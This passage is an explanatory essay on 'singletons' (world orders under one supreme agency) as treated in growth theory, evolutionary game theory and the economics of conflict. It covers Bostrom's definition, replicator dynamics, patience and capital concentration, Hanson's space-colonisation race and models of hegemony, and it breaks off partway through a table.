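# Singletons in models of long-run evolution and economic growth

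## What a singleton is and what the models describe

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with a single member. Models of long-run evolution and economic growth usually describe many competing parties, none of which controls the overall outcome. Populations reproduce, firms invest and states fight, and their interactions determine the path of evolution and growth. An agency with supreme power could instead choose the path, and might speed growth up, hold it back or end it. Economists and biologists have no standard model of such a world, but parts of one can be found in growth theory, evolutionary game theory, the economics of conflict, the mathematics of populations and macrostrategy, which is the study of how present choices affect the very long-run future of civilisation.

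### The definition

According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), the top agency in a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It needs to be supreme only among those within reach, so several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were close enough to interfere.

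The definition does not specify the kind of agency. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that no other party could threaten or thwart could all qualify. Bostrom also allowed for two cases in which nobody rules in the ordinary sense. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept the same fundamental values. In the other, people adopt a moral code that tells them to favor its other followers. Once enough people have adopted it and can check on one another, the holdouts gain by joining, and the code becomes universal. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, humanity would need to behave roughly like a coherent agent to count as a singleton.

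A singleton may contain many different independent parties with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. LessWrong's entry *Singleton* also allows for one that destroys the civilisation it came from. Bostrom holds that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which every party would gain if all held back, but any party that held back alone would lose out. He had in mind arms races, a race to colonise space that uses up the resources of the cosmos, and evolutionary pressures that lead to results nobody wants.

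The same concentration of power removes a safeguard against stagnation. When one state among many stagnates, its rivals overtake it, its people emigrate, foreign technology arrives, or a neighbour's success inspires reform. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so when it stagnates, the whole world does too.

The concept is broad, and some kinds of singleton fit growth models better than others. In a model where one agent sets the course of development, that agent must be able to rank whole paths and carry out the one it prefers. A government or a machine might do that. A shared moral code would do it only if the code settled questions such as how much to save and how many descendants to have. A code that merely forbade war would leave those choices to individuals. Bostrom likewise requires the code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world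 society.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He called the question open and thought the hypothesis "more likely true than not", but gave no probability. His historical argument is that social organisation has tended towards larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to multinational organisations, regional alliances and global governance institutions. If this trend continues far enough, it ends in a single unit. He expected better surveillance, communications and artificial intelligence to help a singleton form, and cryptography to hinder the kinds that depend on strong central control. Catastrophe might also help, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

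The trend is weaker evidence than it may look. It is a trend in the scale at which people organise, but a singleton also needs supremacy, and today's global institutions, the latest in the series, could not put down a challenge from a great power. The word "eventually" also makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, since only extinction, or a dispersal through space too wide for any agency to span, would show it to be false.

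The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that the struggle of individuals and groups for recognition, channelled by a system of states with no authority above them, must end in a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied that very little apart from death is beyond the power of free will and social construction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *World Government* describes Wendt as something of an outlier and adds that practically no one in these debates endorses a coercive, centralised world government. The lack of support is weak evidence about whether such a state will arise. Even if Wendt is right, his world state would be a singleton only if it could also defeat every challenge, and a singleton does not have to be legitimate or a state.

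### Singleton, hegemon and planner

A hegemon is much stronger than every other agent, but its rivals or subjects can still challenge or replace it. There have been many hegemons in history. Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, counted the years in which a single state ruled each of several regions. They found hegemonic rule in China for roughly 72 percent of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, in Egypt for 87 percent of the 1,617 years from 2686 BCE, and in Persia for 84 percent of the 1,201 years from 550 BCE. Hegemony lapsed at times in all three regions. China had five interregna, which averaged about 125 years each, based on the 72 percent figure.

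In the simpler model in *Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica 2022), two societies compete for two units of land, and hegemony means that one of them occupies both. The occupied society can rebel, and if it wins, a balance of power returns. The hegemon therefore meets neither of Bostrom's conditions, because it cannot rule out an internal threat and does not control the outsiders who remain within reach.

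Bostrom had used "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, which classifies possible futures for machine intelligence, Takahashi (2023) provided a sharper test by redefining the term as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. Under this definition, a singleton can counter every move, while a hegemon can counter most of them. But nobody can list all possible moves in advance, so a very secure hegemon would look the same as a singleton until a serious challenge came.

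The planner in growth theory is a mathematical device. Economists suppose that one decision-maker chooses consumption and investment for the whole economy at every date to maximize total present and future well-being, usually giving later well-being less weight. They do not model whether people obey or resist the planner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, compares a world with transformative AI, where consumption grows faster and humanity may die out, with a world without it, and computes the point at which a "benevolent social planner" would be indifferent between them. In one version, the yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption towards a ceiling, and the long-run risk that the planner would accept is rather small. This result shows what a given set of preferences implies, whether or not anyone actually has the planner's power.

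A planner's path therefore predicts what a singleton would do only if the singleton has preferences of the form in the model, keeps them, and can carry out the plan without using much of the economy's resources to stay in power.

### Two equations

Nearly all the models start from a simple law of growth. If x is the size of something and g its growth rate, then

dx/dt = gx

The amount added in each short interval is proportional to the amount already there. If g is constant, x grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/g years. At 3.5 percent a year, the doubling time is about 20 years. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2007) gives the same doubling time for the world economy since the Industrial Revolution. A thousand years at that rate would bring fifty doublings, which multiply the starting amount by about a million billion.

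Over long periods, g has varied greatly. Bostrom's population figures run from about 5 million people 10,000 years ago to 200 million in the year 1, one billion in 1835 and 6.6 billion when he wrote. These figures imply average growth of roughly 0.05 percent a year in the first interval, 0.09 percent in the second and 1.1 percent in the third. The models differ mainly in what determines g, which may be technology, crowding, war or somebody's decision.

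The second equation concerns competition between lineages, that is, lines of agents, firms, societies or programs that pass their traits on to successors. Let each lineage i grow at its own rate gᵢ, which is its fitness, and let sᵢ be its share of the total. Then

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average growth rate, with each lineage weighted by its share. This is the replicator equation. A lineage's share rises when the lineage grows faster than the average and falls when it grows more slowly. Selection, in this sense, is the change in the mix.

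A small difference in growth rates is enough for one lineage to take over, if the difference lasts. Suppose that one lineage grows at 3 percent a year and another at 2 percent, and that the faster one starts with a hundredth of the total. The ratio of the faster to the slower rises by 1 percent a year, so the faster lineage reaches half of the total after about 460 years and 99 percent after about 920. The average growth rate rises from 2.01 percent to almost 3, although neither lineage has changed its behaviour. The equation describes each lineage's share of the total, not the size of the total. If the two rates were −1 and −2 percent, the first lineage would still take over, while both shrank toward zero.

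Biologists usually let fitness depend on who else is present, as the payoff in a game depends on what the other players do. The replicator equation then has a limitation that matters for any world in which growth stops. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, derived the equation for population shares from the equations for absolute numbers. They found that the shares can be calculated without the totals if all types would grow at the same rate without interactions, or if the total population grows without bound. In a bounded population whose types differ in their intrinsic growth rates, the replicator equation still holds as an accounting identity, but the growth rates in it depend on the totals as well as the shares.

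The error can reverse a prediction. In one of their examples, a cooperative type dies out in competition with a selfish type when both have an intrinsic growth rate of 1. If the cooperators' rate is instead 1.5 and the interactions stay the same, the two types coexist, with cooperators making up about 18 percent of the population.

When conditions vary from year to year, fitness depends on compound growth over the long run. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses this measure in a model of competing AI lineages. For example, a lineage might triple in good years and shrink to a fifth of its size in bad ones, with good and bad years equally common. Its average yearly growth is 60 percent, but it dies out because a good year and a bad year together leave it at three fifths of its former size.

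### What grows, and where it can end

The x in the first equation may stand for population, economic output, knowledge or territory. These need not move together, so the claim that a singleton "stops growth" is incomplete without a specified quantity. According to figures Bostrom cites, world output rose by some 3,700 percent over the twentieth century, and output per person by some 860 percent. The difference reflects a roughly fourfold rise in population. If population had stayed constant and output per person had followed the same course, output would still have grown by more than 2 percent a year. A society might likewise stop expanding its territory but keep learning.

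Bostrom sorted humanity's possible futures by level of development into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. "Posthumanity" means a level of development high enough to change the human condition radically. Growth models sort futures by the shape of the path, which gives a slightly different list: extinction, repeated collapse, bounded persistence, and growth to physical limits. A posthuman civilisation could fall under either of the last two.

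Extinction is permanent, so its cumulative probability can only rise with time, at a speed that depends on the hazard rate. This is the chance that a civilisation ends in a given year if it has survived until then. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent, a civilisation has a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. Any constant hazard, however small, eventually makes extinction certain. To survive indefinitely, a civilisation needs its hazard rate to fall towards zero quickly enough. Bostrom mentions reasons why it might fall, such as self-sustaining colonies in space.

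Repeated collapse requires a cause strong enough to bring down every civilisation but too weak to kill the species. If each cycle has some chance of ending the pattern, through either lasting growth or extinction, the pattern ends with probability one unless that chance shrinks fast enough. With a constant 1 percent chance per cycle, fewer than one history in a hundred would still be cycling after 500 rounds. Chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also make an end certain, but if they fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of all histories cycle for ever. Bostrom concluded that the scenario becomes less likely as the time span lengthens.

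Bounded persistence means that a civilisation survives while its population, output or resource use stays below some finite level. Bostrom thought a permanent technological plateau near the present level unlikely, since a decision to stop would have to bind every country and every underground movement for tens of thousands of years. He nonetheless thought a plateau more likely to last than a cycle of collapse, because a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control might choose to preserve its status quo. But he added that the technology needed to enforce such a halt might itself transform the human condition. This objection applies to a halt to all change, not to a singleton that capped population or territory while letting knowledge grow.

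Growth to physical limits slows even though nobody decides to stop it. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually outpaces. The growth rate of anything that needs a minimum amount of matter or energy per unit must therefore fall towards zero. A plateau also leads to little or no growth, but its ceiling may result from a decision that a later ruler could reverse.

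## What happens when no one is in control

When no agent controls the course of events, what a lineage's members want affects its share of the world only by changing how fast it grows. A large majority may want to spend the world's wealth on art, leisure or care for the weak, and still lose nearly all of its share to a minority that spends nothing on these things. This can happen without anyone intending it, and no one has the power to prevent it.

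### A small cost that compounds

In the earlier example, a lineage that grows at 3 percent a year and starts with 1 percent of the total takes about 460 years to catch up with one that grows at 2 percent. Suppose the two are equally productive, and the second grows more slowly only because it spends an extra 1 percent of its wealth each year on things it values. If they start equal, after 1,000 years the faster one is about 22,000 times larger (e^(0.01 × 1,000)), and the slower one holds less than 0.005 percent of the total.

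Over the same thousand years, the slower lineage's wealth has multiplied almost 500 million times, and if its members cared only about their own consumption they might have nothing to regret. Their shrinking share matters if they care about what the world as a whole is like. It also matters if the total cannot grow, for example because land or energy is fixed. If the gap of one percentage point persists in that case, then once the faster lineage holds nearly everything it can barely grow, and the slower lineage shrinks by almost 1 percent a year, halving about every 70 years.

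The problem remains even if most lineages want to prevent it. Suppose 99 of a hundred equal lineages spend the extra 1 percent and want most of the world to go on living as they do. Any one of them can keep pace with the hundredth by giving up that spending, but then it loses what it wanted to preserve. The 99 could agree to restrain the hundredth, but they would need a way to enforce the agreement.

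The example works only if the gap in growth rates lasts. With a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, the faster lineage would need about 4,600 years to rise from 1 percent of the total to half, longer than any dynasty has lasted.

### Patience and ownership

Economists have studied a version of this process in which the lineages are households and the trait that matters is patience. Frank Ramsey ended his 1928 paper on saving by conjecturing that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980) confirmed this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* for an economy that has settled into a constant state. The most patient household owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

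The model follows the wealth k of each household:

dk/dt = (r − δ)k + w − c

Here r is the rent that capital earns, δ the rate at which it wears out, w the wage and c the household's consumption. A household gains by postponing consumption if the net return r − δ is higher than its rate of time preference, and by consuming early if the net return is lower. The return falls as capital accumulates. Suppose the most patient household discounts later well-being at 3 percent a year and the others at 4. While the net return is above 3 percent, the patient household has reason to keep saving. Once the return reaches 3 percent, it is content to hold what it has, but the others still prefer to consume early, so they run down their wealth until nothing is left.

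The economy therefore ends up with the capital stock that a planner as patient as its most patient household would choose, although it has no planner and every other household would have preferred a smaller stock. The most patient household ends up owning the capital however many impatient households there are and however small the gap in patience, although a smaller gap should make the process take longer.

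The result needs strong assumptions, which Mitra and Sorger (2013) set out in *On Ramsey's conjecture*: a fixed number of households that live for ever, perfect foresight, competitive markets, time preferences that never change, one household more patient than all the rest, and no borrowing. Becker proved that the constant state exists and is unique, but not that an economy starting elsewhere would reach it. In his version of the model, where time moves in discrete steps, it may not. Later economists constructed examples with cycles and chaos. In one, the impatient households repeatedly run out of capital but rebuild it, so their holdings never settle at zero. In another, even the most patient household repeatedly runs out. Mitra and Sorger proved that when time is continuous, as in Ramsey's original, the most patient household owns everything after some finite time, whatever the starting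 point. The result can therefore depend on how the model represents time, which is a reason not to treat it as a law.

The rule against borrowing protects impatient households by preventing them from spending wages before they earn them, so they always have wages to live on. Without the rule, they can borrow against all their future earnings and spend the money early. Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that in such an economy the consumption of all but the most patient households falls to zero in finite time.

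When people also trade on their opinions about an uncertain future, their beliefs matter as well as their patience. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied which consumers keep a positive share of consumption in the long run. They found that when nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, survival in this sense depends only on beliefs and on discount factors, which measure patience. Tastes and attitudes to risk don't affect it. Economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event, satisfy this efficiency condition. Other things being equal, the survivors are people who learn from evidence by Bayes' rule and who did not rule out the truth at the start.

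A more patient trader can end up richer than a more accurate one. Suppose that two traders with logarithmic utility bet once a year on a fair coin. The first correctly believes that the chance of heads is 50 percent, and the second thinks it is 60 percent. On average, this mistake makes the second trader's wealth grow about 2 percent a year more slowly than the first's. But if the second discounts the future at 1 percent a year and the first at 4 percent, the second's greater patience adds 3 percent a year to this relative growth, which more than makes up for the mistake. In the long run, the second trader owns almost everything.

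Real markets are incomplete because nobody can buy insurance against every event. Blume and Easley found that their conclusions may fail in such markets, where tastes can affect who survives and accurate beliefs no longer guarantee an advantage. In a later paper, they showed that even in complete markets the earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient.

Impatient households in Becker's economy survive on their wages, which might disappear if machines did all the work. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel used related reasoning in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that inequality spirals upward unless people stop it, and most economists thought he was wrong about the past. According to the summary published with Askwho Casts AI's audio reading, Trammell and Patel ask whether he might be right about a future in which robots do the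 work. In Becker's model, if wages fell to zero, a household that had spent its capital would have nothing to live on, and the outcome would resemble Bewley's. But the model has no taxes, and a government that taxed large fortunes could stop the concentration. Where capital can move abroad, a government that acted alone might drive it away, so governments would again need to coordinate.

Selection among firms might cut out even the patient owners. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), the ecologist Salvador Pueyo imagines an economy where superintelligent machines run firms and governments leave markets alone. Firms grow mainly out of retained earnings, the output that remains after wages, payments to the owners of capital, depreciation and taxes. Selection therefore favours firms that pay out as little as possible. Wages fall to the minimum that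 people need to survive and work, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Firms that pay dividends to households lose ground to firms that have no owners or that belong to other firms. In Pueyo's account, the goals that programmers choose for the machines do not affect this result, because the drive to grow comes from competition between firms.

Becker's patient household ends with all the capital, while Pueyo's households end with no income from capital. The results differ because Becker treats the household as the lineage and Pueyo treats the firm as the lineage. A household that owns a firm can normally decide how much profit to withdraw, and a firm is free of that control only if nobody holds an enforceable claim on it. Pueyo assumes that political and technical constraints have almost disappeared, so his result describes the limit of a tendency and cannot serve as a forecast.

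### A race across space

The most detailed model of selection without control concerns the settlement of other stars. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson considered colonists who send out "seeds", spacecraft that land at a star or another "oasis", build a colony and launch more seeds. He assumed that colonists' values differ or can mutate, that colonies act independently, and that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so each belongs to whoever lands first. He also assumed that technology has stopped changing and that the process has gone on long enough for selection to determine behaviour at the frontier.

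A colony's success depends on the expected number of its seeds that reach the next region:

G = R/(C × A)

R is the quantity of resources the colony has gathered by the time it launches, C is the quantity each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the journey. If G were greater than 1 at the frontier, some colonists could leave a little earlier or fly further, still replace themselves, and pull ahead to become the new frontier. This process stops only when the leading colonists travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, with G equal to 1. Each leading colony then consumes its oasis to launch a great many seeds, and on average one of them founds a new colony.

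Hanson's figures illustrate the waste. If seeds face a constant risk of destruction per unit of distance, doubling their toughness reduces the number needed for one survivor to its square root. A million of these tougher seeds can therefore be worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones, and colonists at the front would spend up to a million times as many resources on each.

Far from the starting point, where the wave of colonisation has settled into a steady shape, selection at the frontier also favours colonists who discount returns that fall behind the wave but do not discount returns that keep up with it at all. The returns from a durable civilisation at an old oasis fall behind, so colonists left there with the same preferences try to catch up with the wave instead of building one. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.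 Most of the colonised volume eventually lies behind the wave, so most of the reachable universe would be largely empty of the things that the first colonists may have wanted to build.

Hanson offered the model partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. A colonisation wave might have passed through our region long ago and left many resources unused. The lack of visible aliens is weak evidence for the model, because we would also see none if no wave had ever started. He proposed more specific tests, such as looking for a missing class of resources that could have supported rapid growth, and for a distant wall of fresh colonisation.

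In a later blog post, *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson argued that the longer the horizon, the more competition limits what anyone can choose. A person who cares only about the next 24 hours need not work or even eat, but someone who cares about the next decade must keep a job and look after friendships. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year but may not survive for decades. He predicted that our descendants will take much longer views than we do, and he criticised people who plan for the distant future as though someone could overrule competition.

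Despite its title, the post offers little argument that agents with long views defeat agents with short ones. It mainly claims that people with long views have more constraints to consider. The results of Becker and of Blume and Easley better support the claim that long views win, at least for capital and under their own assumptions. A reader of the post replied that if competition is so strong that every history ends in the same equilibrium, nothing we do now affects the end, so someone unsure how strong competition will be should concentrate on the cases where it is weak. This is sound advice about where effort can matter, but it gives no reason to think those cases are likely.

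### When the favoured trait changes

In the models of saving and colonisation, selection consistently favours the same traits. Economic history suggests that the favoured traits may also change, because growth alters the conditions under which lineages compete.

Galor and Moav (2000), in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, began with the Malthusian economy, in which land is fixed and any rise in income increases the population until income falls back to subsistence. According to the figures they cite, average income in Europe hardly grew between 500 and 1500, then grew by about 0.1 percent a year from 1500 to 1700 and by 1 percent a year from 1820 to 1870. To explain the change, they proposed a model in which parents inherit different preferences. Some care more about the number of their children, and others care more about each child's "quality", meaning mainly education.

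In *Natural selection and economic growth*, Collins (2011) describes a population that starts close to subsistence. Families that invest in education earn higher wages, and the extra income more than covers the cost, so they can also afford more children than families that prioritize having many. As their share of the population rises, so does the average level of education, and technology improves faster. Better technology makes education more rewarding, until the other families start to invest in it too and growth takes off. After that, the families that care most about education spend so much on each child that they have fewer children than the rest, and their share declines.

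In a simulation by Jason Collins and two colleagues, the take-off comes at about the 45th generation. The education-minded type peaks at just under 5 percent of the population, and after the transition the mix of types returns to what it was before, but the economy changes permanently. A small, temporary minority is enough to trigger this change, although no one intends it. An observer who measured selection for forty generations and projected it forward would wrongly expect the education-minded type to take over.

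The historical data on income, births and schooling would look much the same if something other than an inherited preference had started the process. In a similar model by Oded Galor and David Weil, the trigger is population size, because more people produce more ideas. Collins regarded selection in the model with inherited preferences as in some ways secondary. He also asked why parents in that model consume more than they need to survive, since a lineage that put all its surplus into raising children should come to dominate. Any model that gives every lineage some spending that selection never removes in effect assumes that selection is incomplete.

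Selection may also act on whole societies. Lemin Wu (2015) argued in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* that population growth alone cannot explain why living standards stagnated for so long before the Industrial Revolution. Wu distinguished "subsistence" goods, such as bread, which contribute relatively more to population growth, from "luxuries", such as flowers, circuses and monuments, which contribute relatively more to well-being.

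Population growth holds down the amount of bread per person but not the ratio of luxuries, such as flowers, to bread. If luxury technology had improved only 0.1 percent a year faster than subsistence technology, that ratio would have grown about 22,000-fold in ten thousand years, and people would have become far better off without escaping Malthus's limit on food. Since that did not happen, Wu concluded that something must have kept the two kinds of technology improving at nearly the same rate.

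Wu's answer is migration. People tend to move from places rich in subsistence goods to places rich in luxuries, where life is better, and they bring their methods and customs with them. Conquerors spread theirs too. So ways of life that feed many people spread, even though individuals would rather live where luxuries are plentiful. In his simulations, a very small bias in migration is enough to cancel a strong tendency for living standards to rise.

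In the same model, a change in preferences can permanently raise the standard of living in a single isolated society. If everyone comes to want more luxuries and less food, the population slowly shrinks and the survivors are better off. Contact with other societies undoes this gain, because the taste for luxuries cannot last when people who do not share it keep arriving.

The stagnation that Wu set out to explain is open to doubt. He cites revised estimates in which income per person doubled in England between 1270 and 1700 and almost tripled in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500. In a parallel paper, Wu and three co-authors explored the possibility that the stagnation never occurred. The direction of selection is also uncertain. Another reader of *Long Views Are Competitive* argued that competition between states would prevent a return to subsistence, because states whose people live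 well have surpluses to use against rivals whose people do not. Unlike Wu's luxuries, which add nothing to a society's population, these surpluses add to its strength. Which effect dominates depends on whether societies compete mainly through population or through wealth they can turn into power, and war may favour either.

### Where the argument weakens

If growth rates are fixed, the fastest lineage inevitably takes over, but growth rates often depend on the mix of lineages. Suppose the faster lineage grows at 3 percent a year when it is rare, and its growth rate falls by 0.2 percentage points for every tenth of the total it gains, because its members compete mainly with one another. When it holds half the total, it grows at 2 percent, the same rate as its rival, and the two coexist indefinitely. Biologists know many such cases, including the coexistence of cooperative and selfish types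 in Tarnita and Traulsen's example. But crowding does not help impatient households in Becker's economy, because more capital lowers the return equally for every household.

Lineages can also survive by using different resources. Hanson acknowledged that slower waves of colonists might follow the first and use resources that grow too slowly to interest it. He had not modelled these waves in detail, and he called this perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. A second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79 percent of the first wave's speed, would reach about half of the first wave's volume, since volume grows with the cube of distance. Slower colonists might then occupy half of the reachable universe. Labour provides a similar niche, since an impatient household that has lost all its capital can still earn wages. A niche lasts only as long as the faster lineage cannot or does not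 want to enter it, and machines that could do all human work would eliminate the niche for labour.

Selection requires traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next. If a fraction m of the faster lineage's wealth goes each year to heirs who adopt the slower lineage's habits, the faster lineage's share of the total settles at 1 − m/0.01, where 0.01 is the gap in growth rates. When m is half of 1 percent, the share settles at one half. When m is 1 percent, which is roughly what happens if a thrifty family produces a spendthrift heir once a century, the loss cancels the growth advantage and the share falls towards zero. Becker's result avoids this problem by assuming that households live for ever and their preferences never change, which is not true of human families. Digital agents might come closer, because they can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct the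 errors. Weak inheritance would then offer less protection against selection in a future populated by machines.

A different objection is that selection is strong but does not favour selfish or empty values. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, quotes at length an argument for this that Paul Christiano published the same year. Anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and resist attack, whatever they want the resources for. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will therefore expand as quickly as their rivals and wait until later to spend resources on making people happy. On this view, selection favours patience in altruists and egoists alike. In the two-lineage example, the slower lineage loses its share because it spends 1 percent every year. If it saved instead and did all its spending after a thousand years, it would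 keep its original share.

Tomasik notes that Carl Shulman made a similar argument about space colonisation in 2012. Shulman imagined one civilisation that wants rich and happy lives and another that wants only to expand. The first could also launch the fastest probes it can build, and instruct them to pursue welfare once the expansion is over. A probe must already carry vast amounts of technical and astronomical data, so the extra instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, which is negligible compared with the chance variation in distances and collisions.

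Shulman's argument depends on the race ending. In an endless universe, even a penalty of one in a trillion would eventually be decisive. But because space is expanding, galaxies more than some billions of light-years away can never be reached, so a small disadvantage has only a limited time to accumulate. *Space races* adds that the strength of selection also depends on the number of generations. Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many rounds. If probes can cross very long distances in one flight, there are few rounds and selection is weaker.

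On this reply, patient altruists can preserve their goals, but while the race lasts they must behave almost exactly like everyone else, including burning resources wherever this gains them territory. They keep their share of whatever is left. How much is left depends on how many resources each extra bit of speed uses, and on whether the winners can defend what they hold without using it all up. Shulman expected the waste to be limited, because an agent that values what the resources could later provide has no reason to burn the last oases when there is nowhere further to send a seed.

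The argument also applies only to agents capable of such a plan. They need foresight, self-control over very long periods, and a way to keep their values intact until it is time to spend. A human movement that postponed its purpose for a thousand years would probably have forgotten or changed it by then. Brian Tomasik also suspected that very long horizons bring little advantage over moderately long ones. Corporations and rich people already plan strategically, and he did not see how caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace them. Egoists who expected to live for billions of years would be as patient as any altruist. He concluded that altruism might survive, but as a minority value. He thought much of today's altruism might disappear, because it rests on emotions that do not help anyone compete.

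Patience therefore allows a wider range of values to survive competition, but the outcome need not match what most agents want. Each value's final share would reflect its initial share among patient agents, so a kind but impatient majority would still lose. Patience alone would not produce Bostrom's dystopian scenarios, in which evolution removes everything worth having. Those scenarios require valued activities to put agents at a competitive disadvantage that nobody can postpone.

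The argument also assumes that nobody can restrain the fastest lineage. Hanson (2008) made this condition explicit, writing that the "personalities" that prevail among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete with little coordination. Biologists can therefore predict much from physical limits and selection, without considering what any creature would prefer.

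## How a dominant agent arises

A dominant agent must act as one and hold far more than its rivals. Selection can give one lineage nearly everything, but that lineage may not act as one. The faster lineage in the earlier example might consist of ten thousand firms that share a habit of saving and compete fiercely with one another. Growth theory and the economics of conflict describe several ways a dominant agent could arise. A large agent may grow faster because it is large, a strong society may conquer its neighbours, or one family may slowly gather the power inside a society.

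### When size speeds up growth

So far, most of the lineages have had fixed growth rates. Suppose instead that the rate depends on the lineage's own size:

dx/dt = ax^(1+b)

The percentage growth rate is now ax^b, where a sets the overall pace and b describes returns to scale in growth. If two agents follow this equation separately, with the same a and b, the larger one grows at a higher percentage rate when b is positive, so its relative lead widens. The lead stays fixed when b is zero and shrinks when b is negative.

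If a = 0.02 and b = 1, and two agents start at sizes 1.1 and 1, the leader at first grows at 2.2 percent a year and the other at 2 percent. The leader is 18 percent larger after 20 years, 83 percent larger after 40 years, and eleven times as large after 45 years. At about 45.5 years its size becomes infinite, when the other agent has reached only 11. With b = −1, each agent would add the same 0.02 every year. After 50 years the sizes would be 2.1 and 2, and the lead would have fallen from 10 percent to 5 percent.

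The infinity is an artefact of the equation, which lets the growth rate rise for ever. With b = 1, an agent of size x doubles in 25/x years. Doubling takes 25 years at a size of 1, about 12 weeks at a size of 110, and 13 minutes at a size of one million, which is too short a time to build a power station. Shortages of energy, materials or time would slow the leader well before then, which in the equation means that b falls to zero or below. The equation is therefore useful for showing how a lead can widen, but the date it gives for infinite size is meaningless.

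In this example, the second agent always reaches a given size about 4.5 years after the leader does. At a growth rate of 2 percent, that lag makes the leader about 10 percent larger. If output doubled every year, the same lag would make it about 23 times larger. If both agents eventually reached the same maximum size, the follower would get there 4.5 years later and the lead would disappear. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares the effect of a fixed lag to cyclists spreading out when they reach a downhill stretch, because a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance. In the central scenario of its model of AI adoption, the lag leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been.

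Whether b is positive is an empirical question. Bostrom's figures show world population growing faster as it became larger, which fits a positive b for humanity as a whole. One explanation is that more people produce more ideas. But ideas cross borders, so this pattern does not imply that a large country grows faster than a small one.

In *Singleton Attractors* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, physics student Nathan Langley makes the much stronger claim that one dominant intelligence is the inevitable long-run outcome wherever systems compete by repeatedly improving themselves. But under the equation above, an early lead widens only while b is positive, and rivals might still catch up by copying.

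### Conquest by the strongest

War can produce a dominant society even if large societies grow no faster than small ones. In *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*, Levine and Modica (2012) model how institutions spread through conflict. They point to invasion, missionaries and exploration as ways institutions have spread, and doubt that most spread through voluntary migration to welcoming neighbours.

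The model consists of many identical plots of land, each with the same number of people. In every period, the people on a plot decide how much to produce and consume, how many children to have and which larger society to support. They care only about the present period and their own plot. A set of institutions lasts only if it is incentive-compatible, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to break its rules. Many arrangements are incentive-compatible, because people can punish rule-breakers by shunning them. Once a plot settles into such an arrangement, it stays there until something disrupts it.

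Plots with compatible institutions join to form societies, some of which are expansionary, meaning that they try to spread. A society's strength is its total "free resources", the output it can spare for attack and defence. In each period, an expansionary society at least as strong as its rival has a substantial chance of disrupting one of the rival's plots. A small enough society has a negligible chance against a much larger one. The chance is also negligible for a society that does not try to expand, however rich it is.

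Disruption may bring anarchy rather than conquest, after which the people on the plot try new arrangements until one lasts. If they do not join their strong neighbour, it will probably keep disrupting them until they do. Expansionary societies also retake land they have lost, while a richer but inward-looking society gradually loses territory to invaders.

Levine and Modica proved that if there are enough plots of land and if upsets are rare enough, the world spends nearly all its time under a single expansionary society that holds all the land. This society has the most free resources of any expansionary society with incentive-compatible institutions. A society that admits plots with different institutions is ranked by the free resources of its weakest kind of member.

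A small difference in strength matters so much because an invader must win several unlikely victories before it is large enough for the odds to favor it. Suppose each of these victories has a 1 in 100 chance per generation. A society that falls after two of them lasts about 10,000 generations, and one that falls after three lasts about a million. If history alternated between the two, the stronger would rule about 99 percent of the time. But the model assumes that every plot has some chance of disruption in every period, so even the strongest society eventually has enough bad luck to fall. The model can therefore produce a hegemon but not a singleton.

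Free resources depend on population. Suppose that a plot with z people produces 10√z units of output and that each person needs 1 unit to survive:

| Population | Output | Output per person | Free resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 50 | 2 | 25 |
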